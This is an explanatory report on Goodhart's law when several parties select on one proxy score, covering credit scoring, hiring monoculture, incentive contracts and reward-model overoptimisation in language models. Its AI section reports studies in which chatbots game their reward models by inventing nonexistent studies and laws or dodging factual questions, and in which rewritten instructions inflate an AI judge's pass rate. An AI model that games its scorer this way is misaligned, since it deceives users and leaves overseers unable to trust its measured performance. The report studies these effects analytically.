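# Goodhart's law when several optimising processes select on the same proxy metric

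## What Goodhart's law says, and what changes when several parties select

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the thing it measures once people start using it to make decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. Writers on economics, public policy and machine learning use the law, and most picture one party that picks a measure and one process that raises it. But many measures have several users. Lenders, investors and regulators may all act on the same credit rating. An AI company, its customers and its backers may all use the same ranking, with little idea of how heavily the others rely on it.

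Goodhart stated the law in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the next year, lists his as the first reference to the law. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an essay by Keith Hoskin. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), which goes back to a 1974 talk, put forward a related law that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor.

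Goodhart's original example already involved several parties. According to Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, Bank of England economists found around 1970 that broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits) moved quite predictably with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to competition between the newly freed banks. They bid so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. This competition could break the relationship even if none of the banks cared about it. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, stayed predictable.

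In this report, the goal is what people want a measure to track, such as the real quality of a loan, a study or an answer. A proxy metric, or score, is the measurable stand-in they use to make choices. A selector is any process that keeps, buys, funds, trains or copies things according to their score, whether or not anyone intends it. Hiring committees and markets are both selectors. Selection pressure is how strongly the score determines what survives, so taking one applicant out of a thousand exerts more of it than taking one out of ten. Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in the goal.

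### Four ways a score and its goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the name covers. Its basic model has one decision-maker, "the regulator", who cannot observe the goal and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on the proxy.

Noise in the proxy is enough to produce the regressional variant. Suppose an employer hires on an interview score that equals ability plus luck on the day. The top scorer is probably able and probably lucky. If ability and luck both follow a normal distribution and vary equally, a candidate who scores 20 points above average will, on average, be 10 points above average in ability. Every imperfect measure has this defect, but on its own it never makes harder selection harmful. The employer still gets better people by being choosier, though the improvement is smaller than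 the scores suggest.

In the extremal variant, selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone has checked the measure. For example, among office workers who walk between 3,000 and 12,000 steps a day, a higher count may well be associated with better health, but that pattern is no guide to the health of someone who walks 60,000.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure and leaves the cause of the goal alone. Children who read a lot tend to know many words and to write well. A school that drills word lists can raise vocabulary scores without getting its pupils to read more, and their writing may hardly change.

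The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own aims. For example, a child who earns a coin for each finished book will pick thin books. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

These mechanisms often occur together, and they differ in what happens to the goal. Noise leaves a shortfall; the other three can send the goal into decline while the score goes on rising. Even the adversarial variant, however, keeps a single regulator with a single goal. (Manheim later wrote separately about failures among many interacting agents.)

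### One designer, one optimiser

The clearest evidence on the usual case comes from training language models. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then optimise the chatbot's answers for the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot step by step towards answers that score well. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score.

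Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such optimisation can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human verdicts was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. When they optimised against the proxies, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

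For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve R = d(α − βd). Here d is how far the answers have moved from the original model's, which the researchers measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the damage builds up. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the peak loses the whole gain. For reinforcement learning the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which falls more gently. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in tests up to n = 60,000.

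Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mostly to regressional Goodhart effects and the decline that β produces mostly to extremal ones. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. Their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart effects, and their experiment left out the gap between what people mark as better and what they actually want, which is another source of error.

Later work has found the same pattern in many places, though not everywhere. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran tens of thousands of small simulated tasks and found that the true reward dropped in 19.3% of them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compared best-of-n to an auction won by whoever overestimated the most. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction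 at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the rise and fall on school-level mathematics problems as n grows, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports similar degradation in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

The same effect appears with newer scoring methods. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained models on medical questions, using an AI judge to mark the answers against a written list of criteria. They had a stronger judge mark the same models' answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% about 240 steps into training and then slipped, while the training judge's score for those same answers continued rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score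 fell about 22 points from its peak.

True quality does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that it levelled off, which they credit to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Even so, between 41% and 66% of the gain in score reflected no gain in quality. Their models were small, with one to two billion parameters. Neither of their two reward models checked facts. One rewarded confident detail, and chatbots trained against it invented particulars about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and chatbots trained against it left 67% to 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The kind of failure depends on the particular mistakes in the score, so chatbots trained against the same score can be expected to go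 wrong in the same direction.

### A chatbot that lives by user approval

A chatbot might be scored on user approval, measured by how often people mark its answer as good or prefer it to a rival's. The goal is accurate answers that serve the person who asked. Approval tracks this goal fairly well, but people also approve of flattery, confidence and length.

Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that win approval. The developer then compares several trained versions and releases the one with the highest approval. A public ranking reports the score, and both users and firms that want a customer service chatbot use it to choose one. Investors put money into the top-ranked company, and that money pays for more training. Each choice is reasonable enough for the party making it, and all of them select on approval.

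The selectors in this example are related in three ways. Training and release work in sequence, so the developer chooses among versions that training has already pushed towards approval. Users, firms and investors work in parallel, all acting on the same published score. They do not filter one another's choices, but together they determine how much a high score is worth to the company. The system also forms a loop when selection changes what people score or the data behind the score. Users of the released version rate its answers, those ratings train the next version, and the users may get used to a certain style of answer.

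*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes something close to the sequence and the loop from an engineering perspective. It compares three ways of exploiting one scorer's mistakes: changing a model's weights, choosing among its outputs, and rewriting its standing instructions. In one production system, rewriting the instructions raised the pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, while precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi also distinguishes adaptation to a fixed scorer from cases where someone revises the scorer too. Wahi treats the three methods as options a developer might choose between, whereas in the chatbot story different organisations use them and their effects accumulate.

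Repeatedly retraining the reward model can reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained it on new comparisons in each of four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, though a little remained at the end. But the gold model, which defined quality in the experiment, labelled those comparisons. When the new data is user approval instead, retraining can correct a reward model that predicts approval badly, but it has no obvious way to correct for users who approve of the wrong thing.

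### What a single designer has and a group lacks

A single designer can know the total pressure on the score. Gao and colleagues could plot quality against KL distance because they knew how many samples they had drawn and how far training had gone. An investor looking at a ranking sees the winning score but not how many versions the developer discarded to reach it. Pooling their records would still not give the total pressure. Reinforcement learning covers far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using that distance to compare the two methods. If two methods inside one laboratory have no common unit, it is hard to see what unit could measure both a training run and a purchasing decision.

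A designer can also stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop that provably avoids the drop in true reward, given a bound on how far the proxy may differ from the goal. The rule assumes that optimisation ends when the designer stops training. But if a chatbot company stops at the right point, users, firms and investors still choose by approval, and they may choose a rival that kept training.

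Finally, when one party selects, the goal belongs to the designer, who can say what the score was for and pay to check it. Even then, checking is expensive. The stronger judge that Yang and colleagues used cost twenty times as much as the training judge, so they consulted it only every 20 steps. When several parties select, it is unclear who should pay for a check or what it should check. The user wants a correct answer, the firm may want fewer complaints, and the investor wants a return. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a proxy and the goal "which the optimizer intends". With several optimisers there may be several such goals, and approval can remain a good proxy for the investor's goal long after it has stopped being one for the user's.

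## How selection adds up when every stage uses the same score

By the time an investor looks at a chatbot, the training process, the developer and customers may all have selected it using the same approval score. We can calculate the combined effect of these selections with a simple model. Each candidate, which could be a chatbot version, a loan or a job applicant, has a score M = G + e, where G is its true quality (the goal) and e is the error in the score. We assume that G and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. How good is the candidate with the highest of n scores?

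### The best of ten winners

Quality and error are independent and normal, so their sum, the score M, is also normal, with variance V = V_G + V_e. A candidate with score M has an expected quality of M × V_G/V. If quality and error have equal variance, quality makes up half of any score on average, as in the earlier example of hiring on interview scores.

The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (average zero, variance one) is below x with probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single draw is below x. The average of that largest draw, m(n), is about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. The top score therefore averages m(n) × √V. Because selection used only M, the rule for the expected goal also applies to the winner, whose expected goal is m(n) × V_G/√V.

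With both variances set to one, the figures are:

| Versions the winner beat or matched | Expected score | Expected goal | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

A lab that tests ten versions and releases the one with the highest score is in the second row. If ten labs do this and customers choose the released version with the highest score, the market is in the third row. That version has the highest score of all 100 tested, although customers think they are choosing from only ten.

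In this model, more selection still raises the goal, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before (1.09, then 0.69, then 0.52) and the overstatement grows as fast as the goal. Anyone who knows the two variances can correct the winning score by halving it, without knowing how many rivals it beat. But the variances describe all the chatbot versions, including those that labs tested in private and discarded, and outsiders rarely have data on those.

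Selectors that work in parallel have a different effect. If fifty investors rank the same ten released chatbots by the same score, they all pick the same winner, and its expected goal is still 1.77. Their agreement doesn't corroborate the choice, because they all used the same measurement. However, they do increase the reward for getting the top score, and so the incentive to game it.

### A fresh measurement

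Now let the market test the ten released versions again, using a measurement whose error is independent of the old one, and take whichever comes top. Numerical integration puts the winner's expected goal at about 1.90, compared with 1.77 when the market reuses the old score. Ranking the ten by the sum of both scores gives about 2.01. Running both tests on all 100 versions would give about 2.05, so a second test of the ten finalists achieves most of what a second test of everything would. (Perfect knowledge of all 100 would give 2.51.)

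A new score improves selection by measuring differences in quality that the old score missed. Versions with the same old score still differ in quality, and sorting by that score again increases selection pressure without adding information that could separate them.

A second measurement helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's errors. Suppose a lab uses one AI judge to choose which model to release, and a customer uses another to check it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent such judges are likely to be. They compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure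 was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of any number of judges removes at most half of the error variance, so a thousand such judges are no better than two whose errors are independent.

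### When more selection lowers the goal

In the model above, stricter selection never hurts, but this depends on errors being normal and unrelated to quality. Suppose instead that one version in a thousand sets off a fault in the scoring and scores 10 although its true quality is −3, while all other versions follow the model. A lab that picks the best of ten will release a faulty version about once in a hundred times, and the expected true quality of its release is 1.05, only slightly lower than without the fault. The best of 100 is faulty about one time in ten, and its expected true quality is 1.32. The best of 1,000 is faulty 63% of the time, and its expected true quality is −1.05. A lab reviewing its own releases would see almost nothing wrong, because faulty versions become the usual result only when further stages select on the same score.

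This example combines two ingredients, rare but very large errors and a link between error and poor quality. They do different things.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, varied the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. With normal errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors follow an exponential distribution and quality has an upper limit, the goal eventually stops improving, but further selection does no harm. If the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, the goal rises and then falls with more selection.

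The fall comes from a property of power laws. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1 and the density of errors falls off as x^−3.5. Errors larger than some high value x then exceed it by two-thirds of x on average. To pass a threshold of 3, a candidate with a quality of 1 needs an error of at least 2, and those that pass score 4.33 on average. A candidate with a quality of 0 needs an error of at least 3. Fewer of these pass, but those that do score 5 on average. The worst candidates that pass therefore tend to have the highest scores, and raising the threshold removes the better ones faster.

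As long as error and quality remain independent, a better candidate is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so the average quality of those who pass cannot drop below the average of the whole pool. Extreme selection brings average quality back down to that level.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide for such cases. It can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, which most people would consider superb, the limit is the top 14%. At 0.995 it is about one in ten. A lab that keeps one version in ten and a market that keeps one lab in ten are each roughly at that limit. But if both use the same score, together they keep one version in a hundred, which would need a correlation of 0.99995.

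Heavy-tailed errors do not always lead to a fall. If quality has an even heavier tail than error, as it might among start-up companies, the top scores become an excellent guide to quality. Even when error has the heavier tail, the harm may appear only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, quality and error both followed power laws, and the harm appeared only when selection reached about one in four million, compared with around one in 256 for a bounded goal with the same overall noise.

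A capped score, such as a five-star rating, offers less protection than one might expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tentatively suggest that a decent score for a disastrous outcome is also an enormous error. The size of that error then depends on how bad the worst candidates can be.

The second ingredient, dependence between error and quality, removes the limit on the damage. In the worst case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, so routine checks of averages and spreads would not reveal the problem. But worse candidates have heavier-tailed errors, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter. They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes what users ask for next. Across 100,000 possible settings, score and goal had a correlation of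 0.8, yet the setting with the top score had a goal value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined dependence more systematically and named the possible outcomes. In the benign case, the score stops distinguishing among the top candidates, but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The worked example with normal errors is benign, and Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that a normal model stays benign under any degree of dependence, provided quality varies more than error.

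In their strong case, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where quality is lowest. The expected goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by four when b = 3 and by eight when b = 4. A lighter tail therefore makes the expected goal shrink faster, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. This is because, with a lighter tail, only the poorest candidates produce very large errors, so a very high score is a stronger sign of very low quality.

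Both papers describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, using distributions that the researchers chose. Neither measured the errors in a real score, and without such measurements it is hard to say how many stages can select on a given score before it becomes unreliable. The dependent case does have a plausible counterpart in practice. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, chatbots learned to invent studies and laws, and these inventions both raised their scores and made their answers bad.

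### Small pushes on one system

Selectors can also change what they measure. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) lists five ways agents that each pursue a metric can fail because of one another.

Two of Manheim's five failure modes require no ill will. In accidental steering, several agents together move a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee. In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as when research groups spend so much effort competing for a fixed pot of grants that less research gets done. The other three involve an opponent. It may exploit gaps in a victim's model, as the energy company Enron did when it timed power-plant maintenance to move prices in an automated market. It may feed the victim false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hide true evidence.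 Or it may take over something the victim relies on, such as the reward function of an AI system, which Manheim calls goal co-option.

Group over-optimisation is Manheim's basic model of accidental steering. Each agent i can raise the metric by an amount α_i. Up to a threshold a, the metric equals the goal. Beyond a, raising the metric further lowers the goal. Each α_i is smaller than a, but their sum is larger.

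If the threshold a is 1 and five actors each push the metric up by 0.3, the first actor raises both the metric and the goal to 0.3, and the first three raise them to 0.9. The fourth pushes the metric past the threshold, and the fifth brings it to 1.5. In Manheim's formula, the goal drops suddenly at the threshold and ends at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. In a gentler version, where the goal peaks at 1 and then falls at the rate it rose, it ends at 0.5. Both results are below the 0.9 that three actors would have reached.

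An actor that tests its push in isolation will correctly find it entirely beneficial. The actors fail because nobody adds up their combined push, and this can happen even when they share a single goal. Manheim compares a closely related model to overfishing, where fleets in separate regions each watch their local stock while the whole population approaches collapse.

The pushes in this model add up, whereas successive rounds of selection multiply, so choosing one in ten twice amounts to choosing one in a hundred. In both cases the safe limit applies to the total, so it is not enough for each party to set its own limit. Finding out whether a real metric has such a turning point, and where, requires evidence from outside the model.

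### Firms that share an algorithm

So far, every selector could choose the same winner, but employers cannot all hire the same person, so sharing a score has another drawback for them. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from a common pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used their less accurate private rankings.

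The proof needs two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its runner-up. The firm that chooses second therefore benefits from using a fresh ranking. The other is that a firm benefits when its rival ranks less accurately, since the rival then leaves better people behind.

If an algorithm starts out as accurate as the private rankings and gradually improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the algorithm and its own ranking. At that point, each of two firms using the algorithm does as well as a firm that keeps its private ranking against a rival with the algorithm. But that firm would do better if its rival also went back to a private ranking, which is less accurate. Both firms are therefore better off with private rankings than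 with the shared algorithm. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, both firms strictly prefer to use it, even though they still do worse than they would with private rankings.

The losses in these examples are small. With three candidates and normal errors, the firms lose about 4%. In an example with three firms, each gets 0.551 with the algorithm and would get 0.552 without it. The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way of generating noisy rankings, sharing a ranking makes no difference. For one type of error with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally good independent one. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the private rankings, everyone gains from sharing it.

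Peng and Garg (2023) found in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that sharing one evaluation does much more harm to hiring quality in markets with many firms. If firms judge applicants independently and their errors have light tails, then as the number of firms grows, the market hires almost exclusively the best applicants, however noisy each firm's judgement is. If the firms share one evaluation, adding firms does not reduce the effect of its errors. Applicants are still better off on average with a shared evaluation. The same number find jobs, and anyone who impresses one firm impresses them all, so those who are hired get their first choice.

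The condition about tails is essential because a large market ends up picking people at random when independent errors have long tails, as Peng and Garg (2024) showed in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*. An applicant needs only one firm to overrate them to be hired, so with many firms the outcome depends on each applicant's luckiest evaluation. If the errors have light tails, quality still decides who is hired, because everyone's largest overestimate is about the same size. Long tails make these overestimates vary so much that they outweigh differences in quality. Independent measurement therefore doesn't by itself solve the problem of the heavy-tailed errors described above. It helps if someone combines the measurements, for instance by averaging them, but may not help if each selector acts alone.

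*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) gives a general limit on the loss (this is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon). When firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one they reach by themselves. The argument splits the value of the people firms would hire in the best arrangement into two parts. The first part belongs to people whom an earlier firm has already hired in the actual outcome, so the market has not lost it. The second belongs to people who were still available when the firm chose. The firm could have hired someone at least as good, on average, by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since it chose not to switch, its actual hire must be at least that good on average. The actual outcome is therefore worth at least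 as much as either part, and the larger part is at least half of the total.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe this bound as reassuring, though a loss of up to half is not trivial. The bound also depends on the assumption that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far rankings can violate this assumption, there is no limit on the loss either. The assumption fails exactly when a score systematically favours worse candidates, which is also when extra selection did the most harm.

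Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since argued that the critics of monoculture overstate their case. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated markets of 1,000 candidates under three systems. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of every firm's independent estimate. They did slightly worse when each firm used its own estimate, and worse still when they all used a single ordinary score. This suggests that a shared score does harm because it usually contains only one measurement. A shared score that pools many measurements works better than independent estimates, although Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that someone has to pay to collect them.

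Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning over time the most compelling. They simulated people choosing in turn between two options, with each person taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, people stop trying it and never discover their mistake. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups each kept their own.

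Real hiring data confirm that a common supplier makes decisions more alike. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used pymetrics algorithms to score applicants on computer games. The algorithms recommended that 4% of people who applied to ten positions be rejected from all ten, more than chance predicts. Yet every applicant would have passed at least one of pymetrics' models. In a simulation where people applied more widely, they had to send 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

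Some of this may be due to weaker applicants rather than shared error. Bommasani and colleagues note that rejections looked statistically independent in an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to large American companies. But studies of that kind use invented applicants, who probably differ less from one another than real ones do. The records also do not show how well people performed once hired, so we cannot tell from them whether employers chose worse as a group.

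## How gaming grows as more parties rely on a score

Most people and firms change what they do when others score them, unlike a finished chatbot, which stays the same however many investors rank it. Borrowers rearrange their debts, schools change their lessons and websites rewrite their pages. How far they go depends on what they stand to gain, which usually grows when another party starts to use the score.

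### Effort moves to what the score measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed a dispute over paying teachers bonuses for good test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and written and spoken expression.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher does some of both even without a bonus. The best bonus per point on the test is

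α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. The C terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort rises, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the test's error. A noisier test makes the denominator larger and the bonus smaller, because a cautious teacher wants compensation for uncertain pay.

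The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ in the top line is the effort on thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. Suppose it is one half, and effort on thinking is worth three times as much as effort on basic skills. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills then gains 1 and loses 1.5, so the best bonus is negative, however accurate the test. Since teachers could easily lower their pupils' results to collect a negative bonus, the employer should offer no bonus. If effort on basic skills instead makes thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

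Even a small bonus can do great damage when a worker can move effort freely between tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a builder working on someone's home can spend time on finishing punctually, which the client can measure, or on care and helpful advice, which the client cannot. They assume that a job done without any care is worthless. A builder on a flat fee is willing to split a reasonable number of hours as the client wishes. The flat fee is therefore best, because any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on the schedule pay more than an hour spent on care, and the builder moves all effort to the schedule.

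Restaurant managers' pay fitted this reasoning. Fast-food franchisees, who own their businesses, kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a manager with a strong bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to someone else.

The employer in this model controls the whole reward, but when a score is widely used, one party rarely does. A head teacher who pays flat salaries cannot stop parents from choosing schools by their test results, or officials from closing schools with poor ones. Teachers respond to all of these pressures together, so restraint by one party may change little.

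### How far the neglect can go

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when the harm from neglecting what isn't measured outweighs the gain in what is. They model the world as a list of attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine keeps raising a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise the proxy further.

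In one example, a content feed has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The goal is to maximise their sum, but their squares may add up to no more than 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, a machine optimising it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

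Their second theorem gives conditions under which the goal can fall below any given level. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of the goal is compact.) Second, at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because they don't guarantee that the attributes missing from the proxy can fall so far. Neth imagines that people value happiness x and beauty y equally, that neither can drop below zero, and that resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25, which is worse for people who started with 3 of each but slightly better for people who started with 2 of each. The conditions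 are too strong because they exclude any goal with a worst possible level, although a proxy can fail in those cases too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. A university department that counts publications meets the condition if no number of insignificant papers could make up for losing all the significant ones. Fully optimising the count must then leave the department worse off than when it started. This is a more convincing case against incomplete proxies, because it doesn't require that outcomes can get worse without limit. But it describes only the end of optimisation, and a department might stop long before then.

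Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to keep the machine from affecting anything outside the proxy. The second is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time, provided the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth replies that the second remedy requires people to measure every attribute and the goal itself, and that they used a proxy because they couldn't measure these. Several users would face a further problem, because when one user revises its proxy, the others still reward the old one.

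### Some people are better at gaming than others

A score could still show who was best if everyone neglected the same things to the same degree, but it becomes less informative when some people are better at raising their scores than others.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, give each person two traits. The first is a natural action, meaning what the person would do if nobody were judging, which for a borrower might be their ordinary way of handling money. The second is gaming ability, which determines how easily the person can go beyond the natural action. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, mentions that people can improve their credit scores by spreading their spending over several cards, even though this makes them no less likely to default. Only some borrowers know about this method and have several cards.

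When nothing depends on the score, nobody games it and it reflects each person's natural action. Once lenders reward high scores, people start to raise theirs, and people who are better at gaming the score raise theirs more. A high score may belong to a careful borrower who games a little or to a careless one who games a lot, and lenders cannot tell which. If the reward grows, differences due to gaming widen while differences in natural action stay the same, so the score reflects gaming ability more and the trait that lenders want to know less.

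Frankel and Kartik, who include credit scoring among the applications of their model, conclude that showing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who already see them. This can happen if the new observers give people another reason to want a high score, even if they don't change the formula or have any contact with the existing observers.

*The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings* (Rona-Tas, 2017) describes how American car insurers, landlords and employers have adopted credit scores built for lending. Rona-Tas focuses on two harms other than gaming. An error in someone's record spreads from loans to housing and work, and a low score can help cause the default it predicts, for instance if someone misses out on a job because of it and then cannot repay a debt. Frankel and Kartik's argument suggests that lenders may be harmed too, because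 the score may predict default less well once others also rely on it.

### What a second user costs the first

The linear model in Frankel and Kartik (2020), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, makes it possible to work out an example. Suppose s users each reward a person by b for every point of the score, so that an extra point is worth s × b in total. Raising the score by a points through gaming costs the person a²/2g, where g is gaming ability. The next point then costs a/g, and the person stops when this equals the reward, at a = s × b × g. If q is the person's true quality, the score is

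x = q + s × b × g.

Users can subtract the average amount of gaming, so only differences between people matter. From here on, q and g are differences from the average, independent of each other and each with a variance of 1.

Each user wants the reward to match quality as closely as possible and takes the current amount of gaming as given. The best linear prediction of q is the score x multiplied by cov(q, x)/var(x), which equals 1/(1 + s²b²). This ratio must equal the weight b that caused the gaming, so b(1 + s²b²) = 1. The mean squared error of the prediction is 1 − b.

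| Users | Weight each gives the score | Total reward per point | Mean squared error for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.90 |

A user with no score would have an error of 1. When a second user arrives, the first user's error rises from 0.32 to 0.50. Both users give the score less weight than the first user did alone, but the reduction is too small to offset the extra demand for high scores. With 30 users, gaming accounts for 90% of the differences between people's scores.

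The newcomer still has a good reason to join, because its own error falls from 1 to 0.50. Together, the two users remove more error than one did alone (1.00 against 0.68). But the newcomer ignores both the first user's loss and the burden that gaming places on the people being scored. That burden rises with the square of the total reward and is about 8.6 times as large with ten users as with one.

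How quickly a score deteriorates depends on how much people differ in gaming ability and how patient the score's users are. If the standard deviation of g were a tenth as large, ten users would have the same error that one user has in the table. A user that could commit in advance to giving the score a lower weight would predict better, but here each user chooses whatever weight currently works best.

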